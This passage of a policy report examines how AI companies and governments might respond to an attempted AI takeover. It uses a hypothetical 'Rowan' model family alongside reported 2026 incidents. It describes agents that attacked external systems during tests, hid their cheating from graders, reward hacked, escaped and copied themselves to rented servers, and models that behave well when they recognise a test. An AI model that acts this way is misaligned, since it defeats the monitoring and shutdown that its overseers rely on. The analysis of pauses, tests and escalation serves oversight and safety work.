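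The strongest evidence for the sceptics comes from OpenAI. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after 7 August, the capacity of GPUs (the specialised chips that do most AI computing) used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers found other uses for the chips, and the capacity used for other classes of model rose by 17.2%, which made up about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that Astra-class work had been using about a quarter of the capacity, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

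The same report gives the number of experiments run per active researcher. The August figure was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025, though the company's computing power had also grown a great deal.

OpenAI replies that it never claimed to have stopped all research. It says the new rules brought great cost and delay, and that staff moved from other projects to security, safety and alignment. Most of the computing power that Astra-class experiments used between 20 July and 6 August went to testing the new safeguards. OpenAI itself published the figures on substitution, and warned that discussions of pacing should consider where the freed computing power goes.

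Which side is right depends on what the pause was for. If the danger was agents escaping from poorly secured training jobs, moving the chips to models and environments that staff considered safer made sense, and the total amount of training doesn't matter. If the danger was that the company's models were improving faster than its ability to control them, the pause achieved much less, because most of the computing power went to improving other models. OpenAI's posts give both reasons. The company also told reporters that the measures were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", so its conduct is only a rough guide to how it would respond to a takeover attempt.

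In the Rowan example, halting Research's training could free enough chips to bring Rowan 2 forward by several weeks. The company should therefore decide how it may use the idle chips when it announces the halt. The safest uses are testing the existing models and running the monitors for Rowan Code. Serving customers' ordinary chat requests would do no harm either.

### Rolling back, retraining or abandoning the lineage

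To resume training, the company has to choose a starting point, and each choice depends on a guess about where the fault entered.

| Choice | What the company does | Where the fault must have entered for this to work |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and continue | Keeps Research's latest checkpoint and trains the bad behaviour out | Anywhere, if further training can really remove it |
| Roll back | Returns to a checkpoint of Research from before the fault appeared | Late in Research's own reinforcement learning, at a point staff can identify |
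| Retrain from the base | Discards Research and begins again from Rowan Base with different tasks and rewards | After Base |
| Abandon the lineage | Builds a new base model, using no text or scores from any Rowan model | Anywhere in the Rowan family, including Base |

Correcting the model and continuing to train it is the cheapest response, and companies do this constantly for minor faults. It is a poor choice after a takeover attempt, because the model may learn to hide the behaviour instead of losing it. OpenAI found that agents in the July tests sometimes tried to erase or alter their own records to hide their cheating from the automatic grader. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read, and there was little sign of agents trying to fool human reviewers. But some agents were already trying to avoid detection, and penalising them when they were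 caught could strengthen that aim.

Rolling back a model depends on knowing when its fault began. Suppose that in March one in a thousand of Rowan Research's attempts included probing the company's network, and that this rate rose gradually to one in fifty by June. That record contains no clean checkpoint, because the March version already probes the network, only less often. OpenAI's graphs show roughly this kind of gradual rise. If a model had learned to behave well under observation, the rise would not appear, and staff would think the fault began later than it did.

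An earlier checkpoint will also acquire the same habit if it goes through the same training. Broken tasks had encouraged OpenAI's agents to look for a way out, and the company says it is difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended when training on such a scale. Staff therefore have to find and repair the tasks that rewarded the fault before a rollback, or the rollback will only delay the fault's return.

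Retraining from Rowan Base removes everything that Research learned in reinforcement learning, useful and harmful. OpenAI seems to have made a similar choice for the model that escaped in September, although it is unclear which weights the fresh run will start from. Retraining this way assumes that Base is sound, which is hard to check directly. A base model mainly continues text and has had no practice at pursuing a task through tools, so it may show no sign of a tendency that would emerge after a few weeks of reinforcement learning. The company could give Rowan Base and an unrelated base model the same short training and see whether only the Rowan model starts to misbehave. This would cost far less than rebuilding the family without knowing whether Base is at fault.

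Abandoning the lineage deals with a fault in Base, but it costs far more than any other option. It also means eventually giving up Chat, Code and Mini, which all descend from Base. The replacement model must not learn from Rowan's outputs, and this may be difficult to ensure because customers have been publishing Rowan's text and code for years.

Even replacing the family with a new one may fail if the problem lies in the company's methods. OpenAI says that reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by unintended means, occurs in all current leading language models. If the takeover attempt at Rowan Research grew out of reward hacking, a new family trained with the same tasks, graders and pressure to finish would be likely to develop the same habit.

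It makes sense to start with the tests that need the fewest resources. Staff can run the scenario that led Research to misbehave in a sealed environment, first on a series of Research's saved checkpoints and then on its siblings. If Code and Research both fail and Chat passes, the evidence points towards reinforcement learning on programming tasks, and retraining from Base is a reasonable bet. If Chat fails too, Base becomes the most likely source of the problem. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because a model may recognise the test and behave well for that reason.

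### Incomplete records and the pressure to resume

All these choices depend on an accurate record of how the models are related, which a company may not have. A company that relies on asking each team what it is running will easily miss a little-used model, like the checkpoint OpenAI overlooked in July.

An accurate family tree can also miss a way the fault spreads, because two models that share no weights can learn the same trick from the same faulty environment. OpenAI was training several research models while the first message board was in use. For every model, the company should therefore record the checkpoint it started from, the models that taught it or wrote its training data, the graders that scored it and the environments it trained in. The record should also include any code Rowan Research wrote for the training system.

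Pressure to resume training begins almost immediately, because rivals keep training and a company's investors can see how much its idle chips cost. The same weekend that OpenAI paused, President Donald Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". Anthropic said in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's.

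OpenAI's condition for resuming in September was that it would do so "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". A company's confidence can rise for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. The Rowan company would find it easier to resist restarting for such reasons if, on Monday, while its staff were still frightened, it wrote down which tests a model must pass before training restarts.

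### Studying a model that is locked away

Locking up the weights protects them from theft and stops staff from using the model casually, but it also hinders the investigation. Investigators can answer some questions from records alone. OpenAI found the rise in misconduct by reviewing the reasoning, actions and final outputs from millions of past attempts in training and testing. But records can't show whether a proposed correction works, or what the model would have done in a situation that never arose, such as whether it would have stopped if someone had told it to.

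To answer those questions, somebody has to run the model again. The Rowan company could do this on an isolated machine, keep the key with two people from different departments, and erase the machine after each session. Outside investigators should be able to ask for particular tests, because the company would benefit from finding that the fault was confined to one model.

The earlier checkpoints need the same protection. Companies delete old checkpoints to save space, and frightened managers might delete Research's to be safe. Deleting them would not affect the copy on the rented servers, and it would destroy the only means of finding out when the fault appeared and whether Code, Chat and Mini have it too.

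## An industry-wide pause

Rowan Research can take all the steps described so far on its own, but its rivals would keep training their models. If those models share the fault in Rowan's, one of them could make the next takeover attempt. If they don't, an industry-wide pause would stop several sound projects because of a problem at one company.

### The shared-cause test

Evidence about Rowan Research bears on a rival's models only if the rival also has whatever caused the attempt. Some causes are much more widely shared than others:

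| Cause of the attempt | Who else probably has it |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking rules to finish a task | Every leading company, since all of them train models this way |
| Faulty training tasks from an outside supplier | The supplier's other customers |
| Something in the text or grades that Rowan models produce | Any company that trained on them |
| A mistake in the Rowan company's own reward code | Nobody |
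| An outsider who stole a password and steered the model | Nobody's models, though other companies may have the same weak security |

The incidents of summer 2026 are mixed evidence for an industry-wide pause. A pause would not have addressed the misunderstanding that gave Anthropic's models internet access. But OpenAI and Anthropic both reward models for finishing tasks, and models from both attacked real systems during tests, so the attacks may share a cause. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that every leading company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. That is a sensible default while the cause is unknown, and it is much less disruptive than a pause.

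Rivals can also test for a shared cause. Suppose three of them run the scenario that led Rowan Research's model to misbehave, each on its own strongest model in a sealed environment. A model fails if it tries to seize power. Investigators start with a 50% probability that the cause is industry-wide. They guess that a model with the fault would fail the test 60% of the time and a model without it 5% of the time. If two of the three models fail, the probability of an industry-wide cause rises to about 98%. If one fails, it rises to only 68%. If none fails, it drops to 7%.

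The last figure is the least reliable, because it assumes that a faulty model would usually show its fault. If such a model recognised the test and failed only 20% of the time, three passes would leave the probability at 37%. Rivals also need the scenario within days, but the Rowan company may not want to share it because it reveals how Research was trained. An outside evaluator could hold the scenario and run it for everyone.

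### What a pause could cover

"Pause" can refer to several different measures, and the ones that are easiest to check are not the most useful.

| What stops | What keeps running | How outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs above an agreed size | All existing models, and smaller runs | Chip counts, electricity use and job records at large data centres |
| Automated AI research, in which models help build their successors | Research by people | With difficulty, since it looks like ordinary coding |
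| New releases | Training and internal deployment | Easily, since releases are public |
| Agents | Chat | Easily for products on sale, with difficulty inside companies |

A freeze on releases would not have affected Rowan Research, which had no customers. A halt to automated research would have stopped its main job, but enforcers would have to distinguish a model improving its successor from one fixing a payroll program. Companies could also get around a size limit on training by putting their chips into many smaller runs, much as OpenAI moved chips from Astra to other models in August.

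Like one company's training halt, an industry-wide one would buy time without repairing existing models.

### Coordinated pausing

The most developed plan for linking one company's bad result to everyone's behaviour is older than these events. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme with five stages:

1. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
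2. When a model fails the tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the capabilities and put safety precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

The scheme's stages are triggered by a model's capabilities, but a takeover attempt is a matter of behavior and may happen outside any test. The early stages would therefore need a new trigger. The Rowan company would be most tempted to delay at the third stage. In July, the victim, Hugging Face, was the first to make the attack public.

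Alaga and Schuett described four versions of a coordinated pause. Pausing could be voluntary, with public pressure as the only enforcement. Developers could agree among themselves to pause under stated conditions. A single auditor could test several developers' models, and all the developers would pause if any model failed. Finally, the law could require both the tests and the pause. They thought the idea promising but saw practical and legal obstacles, above all competition law.

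In 2026 the industry and its critics tried something resembling each version. None of these attempts has produced a working pause.

### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to control them. They also wrote that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the tools and rules that would let people control the speed of automated AI development.

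The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks this explains why so many people signed, since they could support having the option without agreeing on when to use it. The page listed 1,171 names at one point and 1,324 by early August, according to Willison. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In a count that Mowshowitz reproduces, the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI was conspicuously absent.

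Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, said the letter played down the danger because phrases such as "emerging risks" and "security measures" suggest a problem that ordinary engineering can solve. Mowshowitz replies that the vagueness was deliberate and necessary to get so many signatures.

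Company leaders went further. On 12 September, Amodei published the essay calling for slower progress, and within nine hours Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed it. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that they had yet to agree on what "slow" meant. David Sacks, by then a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, their call was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

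The government responded on 29 September, when President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". The accord, which is not legally binding, covers internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

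### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar chose the legal route. Their bill, which they unveiled on 23 September, combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. According to the sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban would cover two kinds of system:

- AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so;
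- AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

The pause would cover other advanced AI development until a new federal agency was running and had set rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as getting around shutdown commands. Companies that broke the rules could face the "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison. The United States would seek similar bans abroad through agreements and export controls.

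The pause would begin when the bill became law, whether or not any model had attempted a takeover. That avoids arguments about triggers, but it leaves the bill without guidance on how to respond to a new incident. The bill's definitions are also hard to apply to the Rowan case. Read literally, the first might already cover models on sale. The second refers to capability, and the Rowan company's lawyers could argue that Research lacked it because the attempt failed.

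Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. It has not become law. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reports that Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech in early December and again asked for a pause and a ban.

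### Why each company waits for the other

In January, before any of this, Hassabis said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. An example with invented numbers shows why a reasonable executive might attach that condition.

Two equally strong companies, Rowan and Alder, must each decide whether to pause for six months. If both carry on, each earns $10 billion, and there is a 10% chance of an AI disaster. If only one pauses, it earns $4 billion, the other earns $15 billion, and the chance falls to 6%. If both pause, each earns $9 billion, and the chance is 2%. A disaster would cost each company $50 billion. Subtracting the expected cost of a disaster from the earnings gives these results, in billions of dollars:

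| | Alder carries on | Alder pauses |
|---|---|---|
| **Rowan carries on** | Rowan 5, Alder 5 | Rowan 12, Alder 1 |
| **Rowan pauses** | Rowan 1, Alder 12 | Rowan 8, Alder 8 |

If Alder carries on, Rowan gets 5 by carrying on and 1 by pausing. If Alder pauses, Rowan gets 12 by carrying on and 8 by pausing. Rowan therefore does better by carrying on whatever Alder does, and Alder is in the same position. So both carry on and get 5 each, when they would have got 8 each by both pausing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

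The result depends heavily on how much a disaster would cost each company. Below $12.5 billion, even a joint pause is not worthwhile, and above $150 billion, each company would pause alone. The companies need an agreement only between those two figures, and much of the disagreement about pausing is about which range the cost falls in. The example counts only the companies' own losses, but most of the harm from a successful takeover would fall on other people, so a government using the same table should put in a much larger number than either company would.

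Suppose Rowan and Alder agree to pause, with inspectors checking. A company that secretly carries on gets 12 if nobody notices. If the inspectors catch it at once, the deal collapses, both companies carry on, and it gets 5. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection is above 57%, or above 33% if there is also a $5 billion fine. Imperfect inspection can therefore sustain a pause if the penalty is large, but a company caught three months into the six-month pause will keep much of its gain.

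A third company outside the agreement can make a joint pause worse than carrying on for the companies that agreed to it. Suppose the third company takes $4 billion of business from each company that pauses, and its own training keeps the chance of disaster at 6%. The joint pause is then worth 2 to each company, less than the 5 each gets by carrying on.

### Anthropic's dropped commitment

Anthropic's policy change of February 2026 is a real example of the same reasoning. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed the company to pause if a model became dangerous enough and the matching safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 of the policy removed this rule, which Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes as a binary trigger.

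Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, the capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. The company's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Stronger models had arrived before longer studies finished. Second, the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company could not achieve some of the strictest safeguards by itself, such as security against the most capable state hackers.

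Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) adds that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic had not yet seen this happen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The policy still provides for delay in two situations. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic has to match them. Under the policy, Anthropic would also "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, and this discretionary clause would cover a takeover attempt by a rival's model. Anthropic has updated the policy since,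 most recently in May.

Critics regard the change as a broken promise. A LessWrong commenter discussing *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company, and encouraged outsiders to hold Anthropic to it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes critics who concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything. This loss of trust is the most damaging consequence for a joint pause, because companies considering one have to believe each other's promises. An Anthropic executive, quoted by Semafor, explained the change to TIME by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

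The table above supports the competitive argument, but that argument doesn't explain everything. Ambiguous thresholds would be just as much of a problem for an industry-wide pause, and Anthropic acknowledged that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking others to act. An attempted takeover may be clearer to outsiders than a score on a biology test, which is a reason to tie a joint pause to events as well as capabilities.

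### Checking that everyone has stopped

Companies can't accept a joint pause unless they can tell whether the others are keeping to it. Three sources of evidence would help, and each has weaknesses that another partly makes up for.

Computing power is the easiest to observe from a distance. The largest training runs need many specialised chips in a few places and use a lot of electricity. An inspector could compare a data centre's chip purchases, power use and job records with what its owner has declared. But a company can spread its work over smaller sites. Reinforcement learning is also hard to distinguish from customer use, because it consists largely of a model attempting tasks. Rowan Research's own training would have looked much like customer use.

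Inspectors inside a company can see what its chips are doing. Amodei proposes that each leading company admit evaluators from an organisation such as METR and give them "employee-like" access. They would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. Amodei reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the evaluators have begun work at Anthropic.

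Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) answers in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. The Rowan and Alder example supports Karpf, because without a fine, inspectors have to be much better at catching cheats. Embedded evaluators could still make a pause verifiable, but somebody else would have to penalize cheating.

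The remaining source is reporting by the companies and their staff. Reports take little effort and can cover places that inspectors might not think to look, and employees who have endorsed a ban on superintelligence might well expose a secret training run. But companies can't report what they haven't noticed, such as the checkpoint that OpenAI overlooked in July. An agreement should therefore treat a company that reports a discovery late because it only just made it differently from one that hid what it knew, since companies would otherwise have a reason not to look.

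### Competition law

Competition law normally forbids rivals to agree to cut output or delay new products, because this harms customers, and a joint pause can look like such an agreement. On 21 September, the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit alleging that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, at the possible expense of paying subscribers. This was nine days after their leaders had endorsed a slower pace, and long before any of them had agreed on terms.

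AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect themselves from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety rules and permission to agree on limits. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

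The companies may not need an antitrust waiver. Miller, a competition lawyer, finds in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests, and Altman has said OpenAI need not wait for an exemption before addressing safety. But in November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), was still asking lawyers whether an agreed slowdown counts as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

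After a takeover attempt, the rivals could reduce the legal risk by sharing only a warning and a test scenario, which is much easier to defend than agreeing not to release products. Each company could then decide for itself, on the same published evidence, whether to stop. This is slower and less certain than a pact, and in the Rowan and Alder example it leaves both companies with their original reason to carry on. A government order would remove that reason without requiring the companies to make a deal with each other. An exemption limited to confirmed attempts, with an expiry date and a public record of what the companies discussed, would be a reasonable compromise.

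### Open weights and China

A pause among companies that keep their weights private would not affect models that anyone can download, which people could keep training on rented machines. In July, more than 50 companies signed a letter defending open-weight models as essential to American leadership in AI, so the industry would probably disagree about whether a pause should cover new ones. The Center for AI Safety notes that many of the best open models are Chinese and that American companies, including some that signed the letter, use them.

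A US pause could leave out Chinese companies, just as the pause in the example leaves out the third company. Amodei accepts this limit and uses it to set the length of any slowdown. If democratic countries slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead, which Amodei regards as a serious risk to national security. This argument rules out a long pause but allows a short one. A three-week pause would use up about a tenth of a six-month American lead.

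Agreements with China could vary in scope, and Amodei ranks the options by difficulty. The easiest is a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves with little human help, would be harder still. Amodei compares it to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other. In September the White House took steps with China towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could carry news of a takeover attempt within hours, but neither country would have to pause in response.

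### When to pause

#### At the first serious attempt

Some people would pause the whole industry immediately and look for the cause afterwards, because finding the cause can take weeks. METR's account of the agents' motives came out more than six weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and a rival's model with the same fault would have been in training throughout. A month's pause would set each company back about equally, so none would fall behind the others. A joint pause could also make the Rowan company more willing to report an attempt, since it would not be the only one to stop.

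That incentive could hurt everyone else, because a company about to lose its lead might be quick to describe an ordinary failure as a takeover attempt. Somebody independent therefore has to confirm the incident first. False alarms would also make companies less willing to pause. If the industry had stopped in July over agents that were trying to pass a test, it might not have agreed to stop again.

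#### Only on evidence of a shared cause

A narrower rule would spare companies whose models are sound. It would also reward companies for using their own tasks, graders and suppliers, which makes their models less likely to have the same fault as a rival's. Capable models would remain available for defence while the Rowan company was still looking for the copy of Research on the rented servers.

But the evidence may come too late, and it would come from companies that lose money if it shows a fault. A clean test is also weak evidence here, because a more deceptive fault will make the results look more reassuring. The rule works only if companies have agreed beforehand who runs the tests and how many failures are enough to trigger a pause.

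#### Not at all

Opponents of any pause think it gives an advantage to people who won't observe it. Sacks argues that slowing down lets adversaries catch up. Attackers would keep any models they had stolen or downloaded while defenders waited for better ones. The economic stakes are also large. Axios put the share of the stock market tied to AI at roughly 40% in July. Amodei wants slower progress but considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because it would delay medical benefits. He favours laws that would limit the speed of progress.

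Opponents also have a fair point about trust, since a pause designed by the market leaders could easily protect their position. In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Olson (2026) identifies the main barrier as lack of trust in the companies and in safety advocates who come from inside them. But the argument about adversaries assumes that the leading country controls the models it is racing to build. After one of those models has attempted a takeover, nobody knows whether that is true, and a lead built on a model that seeks power for itself may be worse than no lead.

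The best answer is probably an automatic pause of about three weeks on automated AI research and new releases, during which rival companies run the shared-cause test. The pause would start when an independent body confirmed an attempt, and it would lapse unless enough models failed the test. Three weeks is too short to establish the cause but long enough to run a scenario prepared in advance, and the disruption would be small enough that companies might agree to the pause before an emergency.

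### How a pause ends

A longer pause needs an agreed way to end, which most proposals leave vague. In 2023, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked for a pause of at least six months but gave no test for when to end it. An October 2025 letter on superintelligence, described in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'* (Nolan, 2025), called for a ban until the technology was reliably safe and controllable, but there is no accepted way to measure safety or controllability.

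Legislated pauses have the same problem. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* reports that a bill by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would stop construction of AI data centres until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law that expressly lifted the moratorium. If Congress couldn't agree on a law, the moratorium would continue indefinitely. The pause in the superintelligence bill would end once a regulator was working. That is easier to recognise, but a hostile administration could delay setting up the regulator, and a friendly one could rush it.

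If a pause ends on a fixed date, companies can wait it out and learn nothing. If it ends on a condition nobody can measure, it lasts until the most impatient company declares the condition met and the others follow. Both problems get worse the longer the pause lasts, because companies accumulate chips and new ideas. Companies that resume at the same time could then make several months of progress in a few weeks, when their staff are least used to supervising it.

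An agreement should therefore name the tests that end the pause, who judges them, and what happens on a fixed date if the results are unclear. That default matters most, because companies have little reason to finish the tests if work resumes automatically, and rivals outside the agreement gain if the pause continues automatically. One workable rule would be to resume in stages, starting with smaller training runs under inspection, and to let companies that had passed the tests go first. This would give every company a reason to spend the pause fixing its models. Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. After a takeover attempt, companies could at least use the time to find out why it happened and whether other companies' models would do the same.

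## Who decides, and what evidence triggers each step

After Rowan Research's takeover attempt, an on-call engineer, the chief executive or a cabinet secretary could be the one who has to order cuts to Rowan Code's permissions or close Rowan Chat to the public. Each would want a different amount of evidence first.

Rules for responding to a takeover attempt can be compared on six points: what event triggers the rule, how sure the decision-maker must be that it happened (the standard of proof), which measures are available, who orders them, how the company can appeal, and when the order expires. No rule now in force covers all six for a failed takeover attempt, though one bill in Congress comes close.

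Most writing on the subject uses the broader term "loss of control", which means that people can no longer constrain an AI system, whether or not it seeks power. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that companies' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation. They also found no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Companies, researchers and legislators have since proposed thresholds.

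### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI has the most specific company rule, which it adopted after the Hugging Face attack. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. If they cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

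The August rule reverses the burden of proof by requiring on-call staff to pause a test after a severe alert unless they can show that the alert is false. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, staff confirmed that agents were misusing the software store but let the test continue. Under the August rule, they would have had to pause it if the alert had counted as severe.

The two half-hours add up to an hour at most, which would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took most of a day to spread through Hugging Face's clusters. But a quick order to pause does not help if the shutdown itself fails, as it did in the September escape.

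A low standard of proof makes sense for research jobs because a mistaken pause loses only an afternoon's work. If the Rowan company applied the same rule to Rowan Code, it would cut off every customer whenever staff failed to disprove an alert within half an hour. The rule also applies only to the activity that set off the alert, so it doesn't cover sibling models that have done nothing.

For less urgent cases, OpenAI was still writing its triggers in August. It planned to define which behaviours require escalation and how to respond at each level of severity. Its examples of such behaviours were getting around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and breaking through another company's security controls. For reinforcement learning, it planned separate thresholds for immediate containment, correcting the model during the run, and correcting it before the next run. The plan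 gave no figures for these thresholds.

OpenAI also promised to clarify who may pause work, isolate systems, notify victims and approve a restart. Two existing bodies rank above the responders: the Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, which makes recommendations to management, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which provides oversight. Neither could meet within half an hour on a Saturday night, so the on-call engineer must have the authority to pause work and isolate systems. People with more time and less stake in the project can decide later whether to restart.

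### Scales of severity

Think tanks and academics have tried to set thresholds that would work across companies. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a February paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, borrow a method from intelligence agencies, which list the signs of a threat in advance and then watch for them. Their seven signs are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift in behaviour. The signs feed a scale of five warning levels above a baseline of zero:

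| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No signs anywhere |
| 1, low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same sign |
| 3, high | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern, or two signs in one system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
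| 5, emergency | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale |

The July attack is hard to place on this scale. The agents were taking a controlled test, which points to Level 1, but they also seized resources, undermined security controls and harmed a real company, which points to Level 4. Someone has to choose between these levels before the scale can trigger a response.

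Tkeshelashvili and colleagues attach no measures to any level and do not say which level applies now. They aim to give officials and engineers a shared picture, much as Britain's terrorism threat levels do. They also warn that by Level 4 a dangerous system may already be in use at scale, and that AI systems act faster than people can respond. This is another reason not to treat the five steps as a ladder, since a company that waited for the warning level to rise before each stricter step might take the step it needed too late.

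*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) matches measures to incidents, starting with whether the loss of control is accidental or adversarial. An accidental loss of control has no adversary. For example, many systems may interact faster than people can supervise them. The right response is a circuit-breaker, an automatic cut-off that people can reset quickly, like the rule that halts trading when share prices fall too fast. In an adversarial loss of control, a system is working against the people trying to stop it. The response then has to escalate deliberately, with more senior officials authorising each successive stage, and every measure stays in place until somebody has verified that the threat is gone.

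| Class | Accidental | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points at which a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against the rogue one |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks, emergency control of computing power | Splitting or shutting down networks, cutting off computing power, an international response |
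| 2 | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production, accepting catastrophic damage to avoid something worse |

The scale begins roughly where a company's own options end. Class 0 includes everything up to disrupting a single data centre, so most of the five steps, and perhaps even withdrawal of the whole Rowan family, would fall into it. The scale can therefore help a government decide whether to shut down a network, but it can't help the Rowan company choose between pausing agents and vetting users.

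The paper is more useful on the copy of Rowan Research on the rented servers. Gruetzemacher describes a short "self-exfiltration window", when a capable system has just become independent but still depends on computers that people can find. The company can't switch those computers off itself, so it needs help within hours from the firm that rents them out, and possibly from the police.

Whether an incident involved an accident or an adversary depends on motive, which investigators learn late. The July attack fits neither category neatly, since the agents were trying to understand a scorer but some of them also tried to cover their tracks. After a suspected takeover attempt, the company should probably assume an adversary until it has evidence otherwise. If it wrongly assumes an accident, it may reset its circuit-breakers while a dormant copy is waiting for the reset.

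China has gone further than most countries in writing AI into its general emergency planning. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines that divide incidents involving generative AI into ten categories and four levels of severity, and set out protocols for prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. But Zhang and colleagues find that China's rules mainly cover harmful content and ordinary security, and that preparation for catastrophes remains underdeveloped.

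A separate voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI uses yellow and red lines. A model that approaches a yellow line gets extra protection and oversight. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on the model's release or further development. Most of the lines concern what a model can do, and a model that had crossed none of them might still attempt a takeover.

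### The AI Kill Switch Act

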